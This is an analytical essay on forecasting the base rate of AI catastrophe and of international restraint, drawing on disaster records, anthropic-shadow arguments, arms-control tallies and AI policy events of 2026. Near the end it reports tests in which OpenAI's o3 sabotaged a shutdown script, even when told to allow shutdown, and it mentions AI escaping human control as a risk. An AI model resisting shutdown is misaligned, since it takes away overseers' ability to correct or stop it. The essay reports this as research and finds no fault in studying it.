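One way to estimate the base rate of catastrophe is to extrapolate from smaller disasters, which have happened often enough to count. A tally that draws on Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour contains 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. That works out to a chance of about 2% a year. In this range, disasters that kill ten times the share of people seem to be about ten times rarer. On that pattern, an event that kills a tenth of humanity has a chance of about 0.2% a year, or once every five centuries.

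The prior hardly matters with 11 events, since adding one imaginary event would raise the chance of another such disaster in the next ten years only from 19% to 20%. The main worry is the quality of the record. The number of known disasters jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people kept better records. The number has been unusually low since about 1950, perhaps because food production has improved and the great powers have avoided war with each other.

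But these figures give the rate of catastrophe from all causes and don't show how that rate depends on a technology's ceiling. All 11 events were wars, famines or epidemics. To use the figures in the comparison, a forecaster has to decide which technologies were responsible for each event.

Neither nuclear nor biological weapons have killed 1% of humanity, so the Jeffreys prior still gives a technology like them a 1/6 chance of killing at least that many. It gives the same chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, and of killing everyone. These can't all be right, because some disasters would kill 1% but not a tenth, or a tenth but not everyone. A forecaster who used the method at all three levels would in effect be predicting that any disaster that killed at least 80 million people would kill all 8 billion.

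The estimate for the other 20 technologies depends on how the forecaster assigns blame. If four of them, including firearms and high explosives, count as causes of wars that killed 1% of humanity, the estimate for all 20 is 4.5 ÷ 21, or 21%, which is higher than the 17% for nuclear and biological weapons. If the forecaster blames only the governments that started the wars, the estimate falls to 2.4%. Including less extreme disasters gives the regression some events to fit, but it could easily make technologies with lower maximum destructiveness look more dangerous. That might be true of past deaths, since people have used guns far more often than atomic bombs, but it would be a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

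### Counting years

So far each technology has counted as one case, whether people have had it for five years or 500. Counting years of exposure would be fairer, since an older technology has had more chances to cause a catastrophe, but the choice of unit can change the answer.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Both use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of an earthquake in the next ten. One gets 33% by treating the past decade as a single case, while the other gets 48% by treating it as ten separate years. Dividing the decade into days or hours would bring the estimate closer to 50%.

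Sevilla and Erdil derive a formula that gives the same answer in any unit. If an event hasn't happened in T years, the chance that it happens in the next t years is:

t ÷ (T + t)

People have had nuclear weapons for 81 years, since 1945, so the formula gives a 10 ÷ (81 + 10), or 11%, chance that these weapons cause a catastrophe in the next ten years, and a 55% chance over the next century. The ten-year figure is more than five times the roughly 2% that the longer record of disasters implies for all causes together. Nuclear weapons may well have made catastrophe more likely, but 81 years without one can't be evidence that they did.

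Sevilla and Erdil explain why such estimates can be too high. Their formula still includes an imaginary event, which has a large effect when the observation period is short. They warn that the formula will perform poorly if there is good reason to expect a long wait, as there is with extinction.

The score has a similar effect when the forecaster counts years instead of technologies. If biological weapons count from 1915, nuclear and biological weapons have 192 years of exposure between them, which gives a 5% chance of catastrophe per technology in the next ten years. If each of the other 20 technologies has existed for a century, they have 2,000 years of exposure between them, and the chance is 0.5%. A high score for AI therefore multiplies the estimate by ten, compared with seven when the forecaster counted technologies.

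Another weakness of counting years of exposure is that every year gets the same weight. The United States had only a few atomic bombs in 1946, while the world's nuclear arsenals peaked in the 1980s. A year without catastrophe in the 1980s is surely better evidence that the world can live with large arsenals than one in 1946. Similarly, several years with today's AI models may provide little evidence about the risk from much more capable ones.

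### Near misses

Counting only catastrophes ignores how close people have come to one. A false alarm that almost led to a nuclear launch seems frightening, but it ended without a launch, so it isn't obvious whether it should raise the estimated base rate.

A model by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, helps to separate these effects. They designed it for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but its structure fits dangerous crises too. In each period there is some chance of a crisis, and each crisis has some chance of being fatal. If the forecaster starts with a uniform prior for both chances, and has seen k crises in N periods, all of which people survived, then:

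chance of a crisis in the next period = (k + 1) ÷ (N + 2)

chance that a crisis is fatal = 1 ÷ (k + 2)

The risk for the next period is the first number multiplied by the second. These are the results for 81 years with different numbers of near misses:

| Near misses | Chance of a crisis each year | Chance that a crisis is fatal | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 33% | 0.80% |
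| 5 | 7.2% | 14% | 1.03% |
| 20 | 25% | 4.5% | 1.15% |

Each additional near miss makes crises look more common but less deadly, and these effects largely cancel out. However many near misses there were, the annual risk would stay below 1.2%, about double the risk with none. This may surprise people who think a long list of close calls proves that the world has been extremely lucky.

The uniform priors explain part of this result. Someone who had studied the false alarms and concluded that each had a 10% chance of starting a war could use that figure instead of 1 ÷ (k + 2), and 20 near misses would then imply an annual risk of 2.5%. Near misses are useful mainly because they give experts something specific to study, such as a faulty radar or an officer who refused to follow a procedure. Experts can't learn this way about a technology that has had no near misses.

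A near miss should also count only towards outcomes it could have led to. An averted launch might have led to the loss of one city, a large nuclear war or nothing at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that evidence for one form of AI harm does not by itself establish another, and that the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily mean extinction. If an AI system damaged a power grid before engineers stopped it, that would be a near miss for a blackout, but it would be a near miss for extinction only if a longer failure could have killed everyone.

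### Whether survivors can learn from an empty record

All these estimates rely on the absence of past human extinctions as evidence of safety. But survivors would see a record with no extinctions however dangerous the world was, so they may not be able to learn anything from it.

Ćirković and colleagues argued that survivors can learn very little from their own history about the chance of a catastrophe that could have killed them all. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and that humans have only a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 100 such planets, 50 have an eruption, and people survive on five of those. People also survive on the 50 planets without an eruption, so only five of the 55 planets with survivors, or 9%, have had one. Survivors who took 9% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without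 limit as eruptions become deadlier. For events certain to kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

If the number of harmless technologies in the record has no bearing on the risk of extinction, a forecaster would be left with the prior whether there were two cases or 100. Scoring AI beside nuclear weapons would then no longer raise the estimate, because the forecaster would have learned nothing from the larger group either.

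Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations without a fatal eruption, and Jill, who lives on Mars and has studied Earth's history. Jill would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so no selection effect prevents her from learning from the record. She can reason that if fatal eruptions were common, the people on Earth would probably be dead by now. Jack knows everything about eruptions that Jill knows. The only difference is that he is Jack and she is Jill, which isn't evidence about how often fatal eruptions happen. So if Jill should conclude that they are rare, Jack should too.

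Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5, but says it doesn't address the forecaster's problem. It gives the number of eruptions survivors should expect to find, given the true rate, whereas a forecaster has to estimate the rate from the number of past eruptions. People's long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. This cancels out the bias, so the observed frequency is a good estimate.

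The opposing intuition often comes from cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where catching only large fish doesn't show that the pond has no small ones. Thomas replies that the size of the holes can be informative. If somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. Similarly, people can discover that they still exist after thousands of generations and learn from it, even though they couldn't have discovered the opposite.

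Thomas's argument seems better. Otherwise, Jack and Jill would have to disagree about volcanoes despite having the same geological evidence, and it is hard to see why they should. But the argument relies on the controversial premise that people should trust known chances in the ordinary way even when those chances affect how many people will exist. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and Thomas deliberately sets that problem aside.

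Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the selection effect in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which considers events that could destroy whole planets. They reasoned that if such events were frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours, so our late arrival suggests the events are rare. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the Earth's formation date shows nothing about the rate of catastrophes if that rate is constant, because a planet's chance of surviving any given length of time then doesn't depend on when it formed.

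Another objection to reasoning from survival is that the answer may depend on which beings count as observers. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that it doesn't, as long as the group is large enough for the question. They also discuss someone who survives a global calamity. That person's survival is some evidence that many others survived, because a given individual is more likely to survive a disaster that spares most people.

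This dispute matters much less for catastrophes short of extinction. If a technology had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have known about it. The absence of such events from the history of technology is therefore evidence about their base rate, whatever one thinks of Jack and Jill, but it is weak evidence because only two technologies resemble AI in how destructive they could be.

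### When people disagree about the score

In the example with 22 technologies, AI has a 17% chance of causing extinction if its ceiling is high and 2.4% if it is low. A forecaster who doesn't know which score is right still has to give an estimate.

A forecaster could avoid the argument by leaving the ceiling out and comparing AI with the whole list. With 22 cases and no extinctions, the estimate is 1/46, or 2.2%. This is lower than either of the other two figures because pooling the groups adds more cases without an extinction. A reader who saw only the 2.2% would not know that the forecaster had treated nuclear weapons and the least dangerous invention on the list as equally good comparisons for AI.

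Averaging uses both figures. If the forecaster puts a probability on the high score, the rules of probability give the combined estimate:

estimate = P(high) × 1/6 + P(low) × 1/42

Some forecasters prefer a geometric average, which multiplies the odds together instead of adding the probabilities, and gives more influence to the low figure:

| Probability that AI's ceiling is high | Ordinary average | Geometric average of the odds |
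|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 15.2% | 13.9% |

Freitas-Groff weighted three ways of counting inventions by how plausible they seemed, which gave an ordinary average of 3.6% and a geometric average of 2.5%. The ordinary average is correct here because the weights are one person's probabilities for two possibilities. The geometric average can be useful for combining the opinions of several people.

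An average doesn't show how far apart the estimates behind it are. An estimate of 9.5% could come from someone evenly split between 17% and 2.4%, or from someone who has good evidence for a figure near 9.5%. Learning more about the most destruction AI could cause should change the first person's estimate a lot, but may give the second no reason to change theirs. The average also requires a probability for the high score. A forecaster who bases that probability on a general feeling about AI risk may count the same worry twice.

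The forecaster could avoid needing that probability by reporting only that the chance is between 2.4% and 17%. This range reflects the uncertainty about the score, but it makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because both ends depend on the Jeffreys prior. If the uniform prior and Haldane's rule are also acceptable, the range runs from 1/484 to 1/4, or 0.2% to 25%. A range also doesn't show which end is more likely, and a government deciding how much to spend on safety would probably act very differently at 0.2% than at 25%.

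The most informative choice is to report both estimates, each with its score. People who disagree about how destructive AI could be can then see how much the disagreement matters and use the figure that fits their own view. But this format makes the two figures look equally sound. The lower one, 2.4%, contradicts its own score if a low score means that AI has less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. Readers may also think that the higher figure reflects the destructive power of nuclear and biological weapons. Stating the number of cases and the prior makes that mistake less likely, because "17%, from two technologies, no extinctions and a Jeffreys prior" shows how little history is behind the estimate.

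## How the score changes the base rate of restraint

States have tried to limit dozens of weapons and have often succeeded, so a forecaster can estimate the base rate of restraint from real outcomes instead of relying on a prior. Attempts to limit nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have succeeded much more often than attempts to limit other weapons. This seems to suggest that a high score for AI should raise the estimate, but the size of the difference depends heavily on what counts as success.

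### Counting attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, list 44 attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter smaller bombs. They describe each result in a few words, such as "failed" or "short lived". They don't score how destructive the weapons could be, so a forecaster needs a rule for sorting the attempts by destructiveness.

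One simple rule puts an attempt in the high-ceiling group if it restricts nuclear, biological or chemical weapons themselves, including their number, testing or location. All other attempts go in the other group, including those to restrict missiles that could carry nuclear warheads and those to restrict poisoned bullets, which could not kill on a large scale.

An attempt counts as a success here if Scharre and Lamberth call it successful, even with some exceptions. It counts as partial if it worked only in part or later collapsed. Japan's restriction of firearms counts as a success because it lasted about 250 years before it ended. Three of the ancient Indian bans drop out because nobody knows whether they worked, leaving 41 attempts.

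Later events have changed two of the results. Scharre and Lamberth counted the limits on the number of American and Russian nuclear weapons as a success, but these now count as a temporary success because the last treaty setting them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that there were no binding limits on the two countries' strategic arsenals for the first time in more than half a century (Guterres (2026), in *Statement by the Secretary-General on the occasion of the expiration*). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should already have started, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

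The other change concerns the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine, which is still a member, said it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't allow that. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. But the treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, and they have destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention President on Announcement of Potential Production and Deployment of Anti-Personnel Mines*. It therefore seems fairer to rate the treaty "partial"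 than "failure".

| Weapons | Date of tally | Success | Partial or temporary | Failure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, biological and chemical | 2022 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 92% |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical | 2026 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| All others | 2022 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 48% |
| All others | 2026 | 13 | 11 | 5 | 45% |

A forecaster would estimate that an attempt to restrain AI had an 83% chance of success if they compared AI only with the first group, and a 45% chance if they compared it with the second. If the 41 attempts were independent, the first group would have a success rate this high by chance only about one time in 40.

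Chemical weapons fit the first group least well, because they don't spread from person to person and it would be hard to kill a tenth of humanity with them. But moving the two attempts that concern only chemical weapons to the other group would slightly widen the gap, to 90% against 45%.

### What the list leaves out

The 83% is a success rate for attempts, and states make no attempt to limit most weapons. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule. If there were another 171 ordinary weapons that states could have tried to limit but didn't, counting them would lower the second group's success rate from 13 in 29 to 13 in 200, or 6.5%. The first group's rate would stay the same, because states have tried to limit all three kinds of weapon in it. The true effect of a high ceiling on restraint may therefore be larger than the gap between the original success rates,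 since fear makes states more likely to try to limit a weapon.

Scharre and Lamberth's list also omits some attempts at restraint. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, describes the Baruch Plan, a failed early proposal to put nuclear technology under international control through the United Nations. Trager also mentions the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Both would be failures by the standard Scharre and Lamberth apply to a submarine ban that states never ratified. But they also count unwritten restraint, so the absence of nuclear weapon use in war since 1945, which they leave out, would be a success. Adding all three would bring the first group to 11 successes in 15, or 73%.

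The one-in-40 figure means very little because the attempts are far from independent. The 12 in the first group cover only three technologies, and at least six of them concern nuclear weapons. The four treaties that created regional nuclear-free zones appear twice, once as limits on testing and again as limits on possession, while five agreements on the number of nuclear weapons and launchers share a single entry. Scharre and Lamberth also think that one success makes the next more likely, and that ancient prohibitions on poison helped make the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons possible.

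### What counts as success

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth call it generally successful, with some exceptions. One was the Soviet Union, which violated the treaty on a large scale. Trager still thinks the treaty greatly reduced the effect of biological weapons on world affairs. Only Syria has recently claimed to have them, and scientists can't admit to working on them. He acknowledges that nobody can be sure what states would have built without the treaty.

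That defence of the convention is reasonable, but a similar result might not be good enough for AI. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that the risk from most past technologies grew with how much people built. Two nuclear power plants, for example, produce about twice as much waste as one. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger everyone, so one state that broke a ban as thoroughly as the Soviet Union broke the convention could cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

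The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, in force since 1970, succeeded in a different way. Many people at the time expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Only nine have them today, which is impressive if the prediction was sound. But those countries' arsenals could still cause the famine described earlier, so the treaty limited the number of nuclear-armed countries much more than it limited the worst damage nuclear weapons could do.

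A forecaster can count only the clearest successes, or count everything except outright failure:

| What counts as success | Nuclear, biological and chemical | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: success without any stated exception or limit | 4 of 12 (33%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| Middle: success with some exceptions | 10 of 12 (83%) | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Loose: anything except failure | 11 of 12 (92%) | 24 of 29 (83%) |

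The gap is large only under the middle definition. Under the strict definition, the first group has four successes: the bans on weapons of mass destruction in space, on nuclear weapons on the seabed and on nuclear weapons in certain regions, and the unwritten restraint on neutron bombs, which kill people but leave buildings largely intact. None of these required a nuclear power to give up the weapons it relied on most. By the same standard, an agreement not to put AI weapons on the moon could count as a success while doing almost nothing about the risk from AI.

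Counting technologies instead of attempts avoids some of these problems, but it leaves only three cases. The Jeffreys prior from the previous section gives these estimates for a fourth technology of the same kind:

| Outcome | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every state gave it up and kept its word | No | No | No | 12.5% |
| A widely accepted treaty bans it for every member | No | Yes | Yes | 62.5% |
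| States accepted some important limit on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.5% |

With so few cases, the estimates again depend heavily on the prior, especially for the first outcome, which has never happened. But most of the difference between 12.5% and 87.5% comes from how restraint is defined. A forecaster who says that states will probably restrain AI should therefore say what states would have to do for it to count as restraint.

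### A high ceiling makes a weapon harder to give up

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a state's desire for arms control depends on how horrible a weapon seems and how useful it is in war. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, kills civilians or threatens political stability. They think usefulness in war usually matters more.

More destructive power can make a weapon both more horrible and more militarily valuable. Nuclear weapons are clearly more horrible than chemical ones, but states have banned chemical weapons outright and kept their nuclear weapons because nuclear weapons give their owners a decisive advantage. Gas also has some military value, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. But most states don't think this is worth the suffering or the risk that the enemy will respond with gas. Lamberth and Scharre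 conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable.

A state can also want to keep a weapon while stopping others from having it. This helps explain why the nuclear agreements on the list limit the testing, spread, number and location of weapons but never require a nuclear power to disarm. A high ceiling seems to make such limits more likely and complete abandonment less likely.

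A forecaster who scores only the ceiling will mix the two effects together. Suppose the forecaster wants to know whether states will ban AI outright, and gives it a ceiling of 9.9. The only past cases are nuclear weapons, with a ceiling of 9.7 and no such ban, and biological weapons, which score 9 and do have one. The similarity formula from the first section gives a 33% chance of a ban. Now suppose the forecaster adds military value as a second attribute, on a scale from 0 to 3, and gives nuclear weapons a 3 and biological weapons a 1:

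| How the forecaster scores AI | Estimated chance of a ban |
|---|---|
| Ceiling only | 33% |
| Ceiling, with military value of 3 | 12% |
| Ceiling, with military value of 1 | 75% |

These scores are invented, but they show that people can agree on the most destruction AI could cause and still disagree about restraint because they disagree about how useful AI is.

Recent events also suggest that a weapon's value can change while its ceiling stays the same. Landmines were as cruel in 2025 as in 1997, but the five countries that left the mine ban treaty cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. New START expired even though nuclear weapons had not become less destructive.

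Whether the danger of AI leads to restraint depends partly on how AI might do harm. If it is dangerous mainly because it helps to make or use other weapons, its danger and its military value will probably rise together. But an AI that escaped human control would threaten its makers as well as their enemies, and that risk makes it less valuable as a weapon. Fear of losing control should therefore be a better reason for restraint than fear of a powerful weapon. This applies only to leaders who believe they could lose control, because those who are confident of keeping it will mostly see the military advantage.

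### Technologies people left alone

Arms control is only one kind of restraint. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though he says many need much more analysis. In his 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, *Paths Untaken*, he stresses that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable.

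Some of the candidate technologies could have caused enormous harm. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb with about 670,000 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Other candidates include French hovertrains, an early Soviet computer network and electric cars in the 1900s. The reasons they were dropped vary widely. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, and conflicts of interest among the French elite ended the hovertrains. In cases like these, the worst possible harm had little or nothing to do with the decision to stop.

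National nuclear programmes are a useful case because some states went ahead and others stopped. States have undertaken or considered about 31 to 38 such programmes. If the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons account for nine of these, states gave up 71% to 76% of the programmes. That is a high rate of restraint for a weapon with such destructive potential, but it still left nine nuclear arsenals. If one uncontrolled AI were enough to cause a catastrophe, a forecaster would care less about the share of countries that stopped than about whether all of them did.

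AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a smaller collection of cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology and didn't. The group has investigated three of them, listed in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*:

| Technology | Estimated value at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
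| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests, political decisions and accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion for Covid-19 | Ethics boards |

The worst harm that two of the three could do is clearly limited, though geoengineering is harder to score. A vaccine trial puts its volunteers at risk, and even a terrible reactor accident would fall far short of killing a tenth of humanity. People can therefore hold back without fearing a global catastrophe. They may respond to a local accident or an ethical rule, and those reasons could also apply to AI.

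It isn't clear how tempted anyone was in these cases. Covid vaccines that arrived a month or two earlier would have saved many lives, but their makers might not have earned much more from them. AI Impacts considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show real resistance to temptation. It expects AI developers to keep more of the value they create, which would make AI harder to resist.

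Neither collection can supply a base rate, because both include only technologies that people held back from, and nobody knows how many tempting technologies there were in total. If Maas's 160 cases came from 1,000, the rate would be 16%, but if they came from 10,000, it would be 1.6%. Technologies that people abandoned early are also easy to miss because they leave few records, and some of the listed ones may have been impractical anyway. The collections are good evidence against the claim that people always build what they can, but they don't show how often restraint happens or how much a high ceiling affects it.

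### What decision-makers believed

Leaders can respond only to the danger they perceive. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that "the bomber will always get through", and that each side in a future war would have to kill women and children faster than the enemy. Winston Churchill had supported putting air power under international control. A historian can use speeches like these to score how destructive people thought bombers could be, without working out whether they were right.

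Likewise, someone who expects AI to kill everyone and someone who finds the idea absurd could read the same laws, speeches and budgets and agree on how dangerous the US government thinks AI is. The estimate for restraint therefore depends less on the forecaster's own view of how destructive AI could be, which further weakens the objection that the reasoning is circular.

This approach is difficult because governments can exaggerate a danger to slow down a rival or play it down to avoid limits on themselves. Their expensive decisions are therefore better evidence of their beliefs than their speeches. Bans can also change beliefs, since a weapon may seem more shameful after states have outlawed it, which is another reason to use evidence from before the decision.

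Scharre and Lamberth say that people did not fully grasp the horror of gas and nuclear weapons until armies used them. If perceived danger drives restraint, restraint should have grown after each weapon's first use, so the two cases offer a test.

Gas fits this fairly well. In 1899 states banned projectiles that released poisonous gas. They knew gas could cause great suffering, but they had not seen it used in a modern war. In the First World War, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording of the ban allowed, and the attempt to keep gas out of war failed. States banned its use again in 1925. By the Second World War gas was no less deadly, but people had seen what it did, and armies mostly kept it off the battlefield.

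They had also learned that gas was not decisive and that several powers could respond with gas of their own. Germany used gas extensively during the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate in kind. This suggests that fear of retaliation mattered at least as much as horror. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which also found that reciprocity was the key to whether armies obeyed the laws of war.

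Nuclear weapons fit this pattern less well. Their use in 1945 quickly led to the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed because the Soviet Union would not agree to strict monitoring. The first treaty to ban some nuclear tests came in 1963, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970. The nuclear powers still haven't disarmed. Fear seems to have made states try to limit the weapon, but the results depended more on its military value and on whether each side could verify the other's compliance. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since nuclear weapons fit only partly.

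If states limit a weapon only after seeing the harm it does, that would be very bad news for AI, because the first catastrophe might leave no chance to act afterwards. But Lamberth and Scharre list several successful pre-emptive limits, including those on biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. It can be easier for states to give up a weapon that their armed forces don't yet depend on. Biological weapons are the most encouraging example because their maximum destructiveness may be very high, although Trager thinks the ban was easier because some powerful countries considered them less effective than their other weapons.

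A smaller disaster might also be enough. AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power still cite old accidents, and that these may have shaped policy for decades. It calls such events "warning shots". But the reaction is hard to predict. Many people concluded from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster that nuclear power should be abolished, rather than that reactors needed a better design. An AI accident that killed a few hundred people could similarly change how bad governments believe the worst case is, even if it provided little evidence about it.

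### AI in 2026

Some people in the United States already act as if AI could be very destructive. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill is good evidence of what its sponsors believe, but weaker evidence of what Congress believes, since Congress has not passed it. If it never passes, it will count as a failed attempt at restraint, like the submarine ban that states never ratified.

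At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it seems to be a response to a danger Anthropic expects rather than one it has seen. Because the delay is costly, it is better evidence of what Anthropic believes than a speech would be. But it is temporary and involves only one company, and Morrow found that unilateral restraint was rare in war.

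The US government's view is harder to score. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its latest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew them from public release. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes both events. Anthropic has since released a newer model, so that restraint was also short-lived. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that the government's perceived ceiling is moderate, or that officials disagree about it. In the surveys described earlier, many AI researchers put the ceiling much higher, but they don't set government policy.

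Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI is too valuable for states to limit by agreement. They expect China to sign a treaty and then cheat, while American law would force American companies to obey. They also think inspectors could not check compliance, because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help to design a protein without any visible change. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control as precedents. They put the chance that a treaty would limit the most advanced AI work in autocratic states at "essentially zero".

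Weak verification is a serious reason to think that a success rate based on centuries of attempts may be too optimistic for the 2020s. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examines 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and finds that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. An AI treaty would also probably need more countries to agree than the Cold War treaties did, because two superpowers could settle most of those terms between themselves.

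But "essentially zero" is too low. Limits on nuclear arsenals, which satellites could help to check, lasted for decades despite Soviet cheating on biological weapons. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that advanced chips and the machines that make them are concentrated in the United States and allied countries, and that this advantage could last five to ten years. Inspectors might be able to monitor those chips. Lamberth and Scharre suggest restricting computing hardware as one way to verify an agreement, though they consider a complete ban on military AI unworkable and think bans on particular uses are more promising.

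Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and sabotaged it in seven of 100 when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of the most advanced systems. They want the United States to deny chips, software and expertise to China and other adversaries while developing its own AI as fast as possible.

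This is close to what the nuclear powers did when they kept their own weapons and tried to stop others from getting them. Scharre and Lamberth use the term "security cartels" for agreements whose members keep a technology while trying to deny it to others, and say that those for missiles and conventional weapons have had some success. If the policy worked, it would count as a success for restraint under the loose definition, even though the United States would be building more powerful AI as fast as it could.
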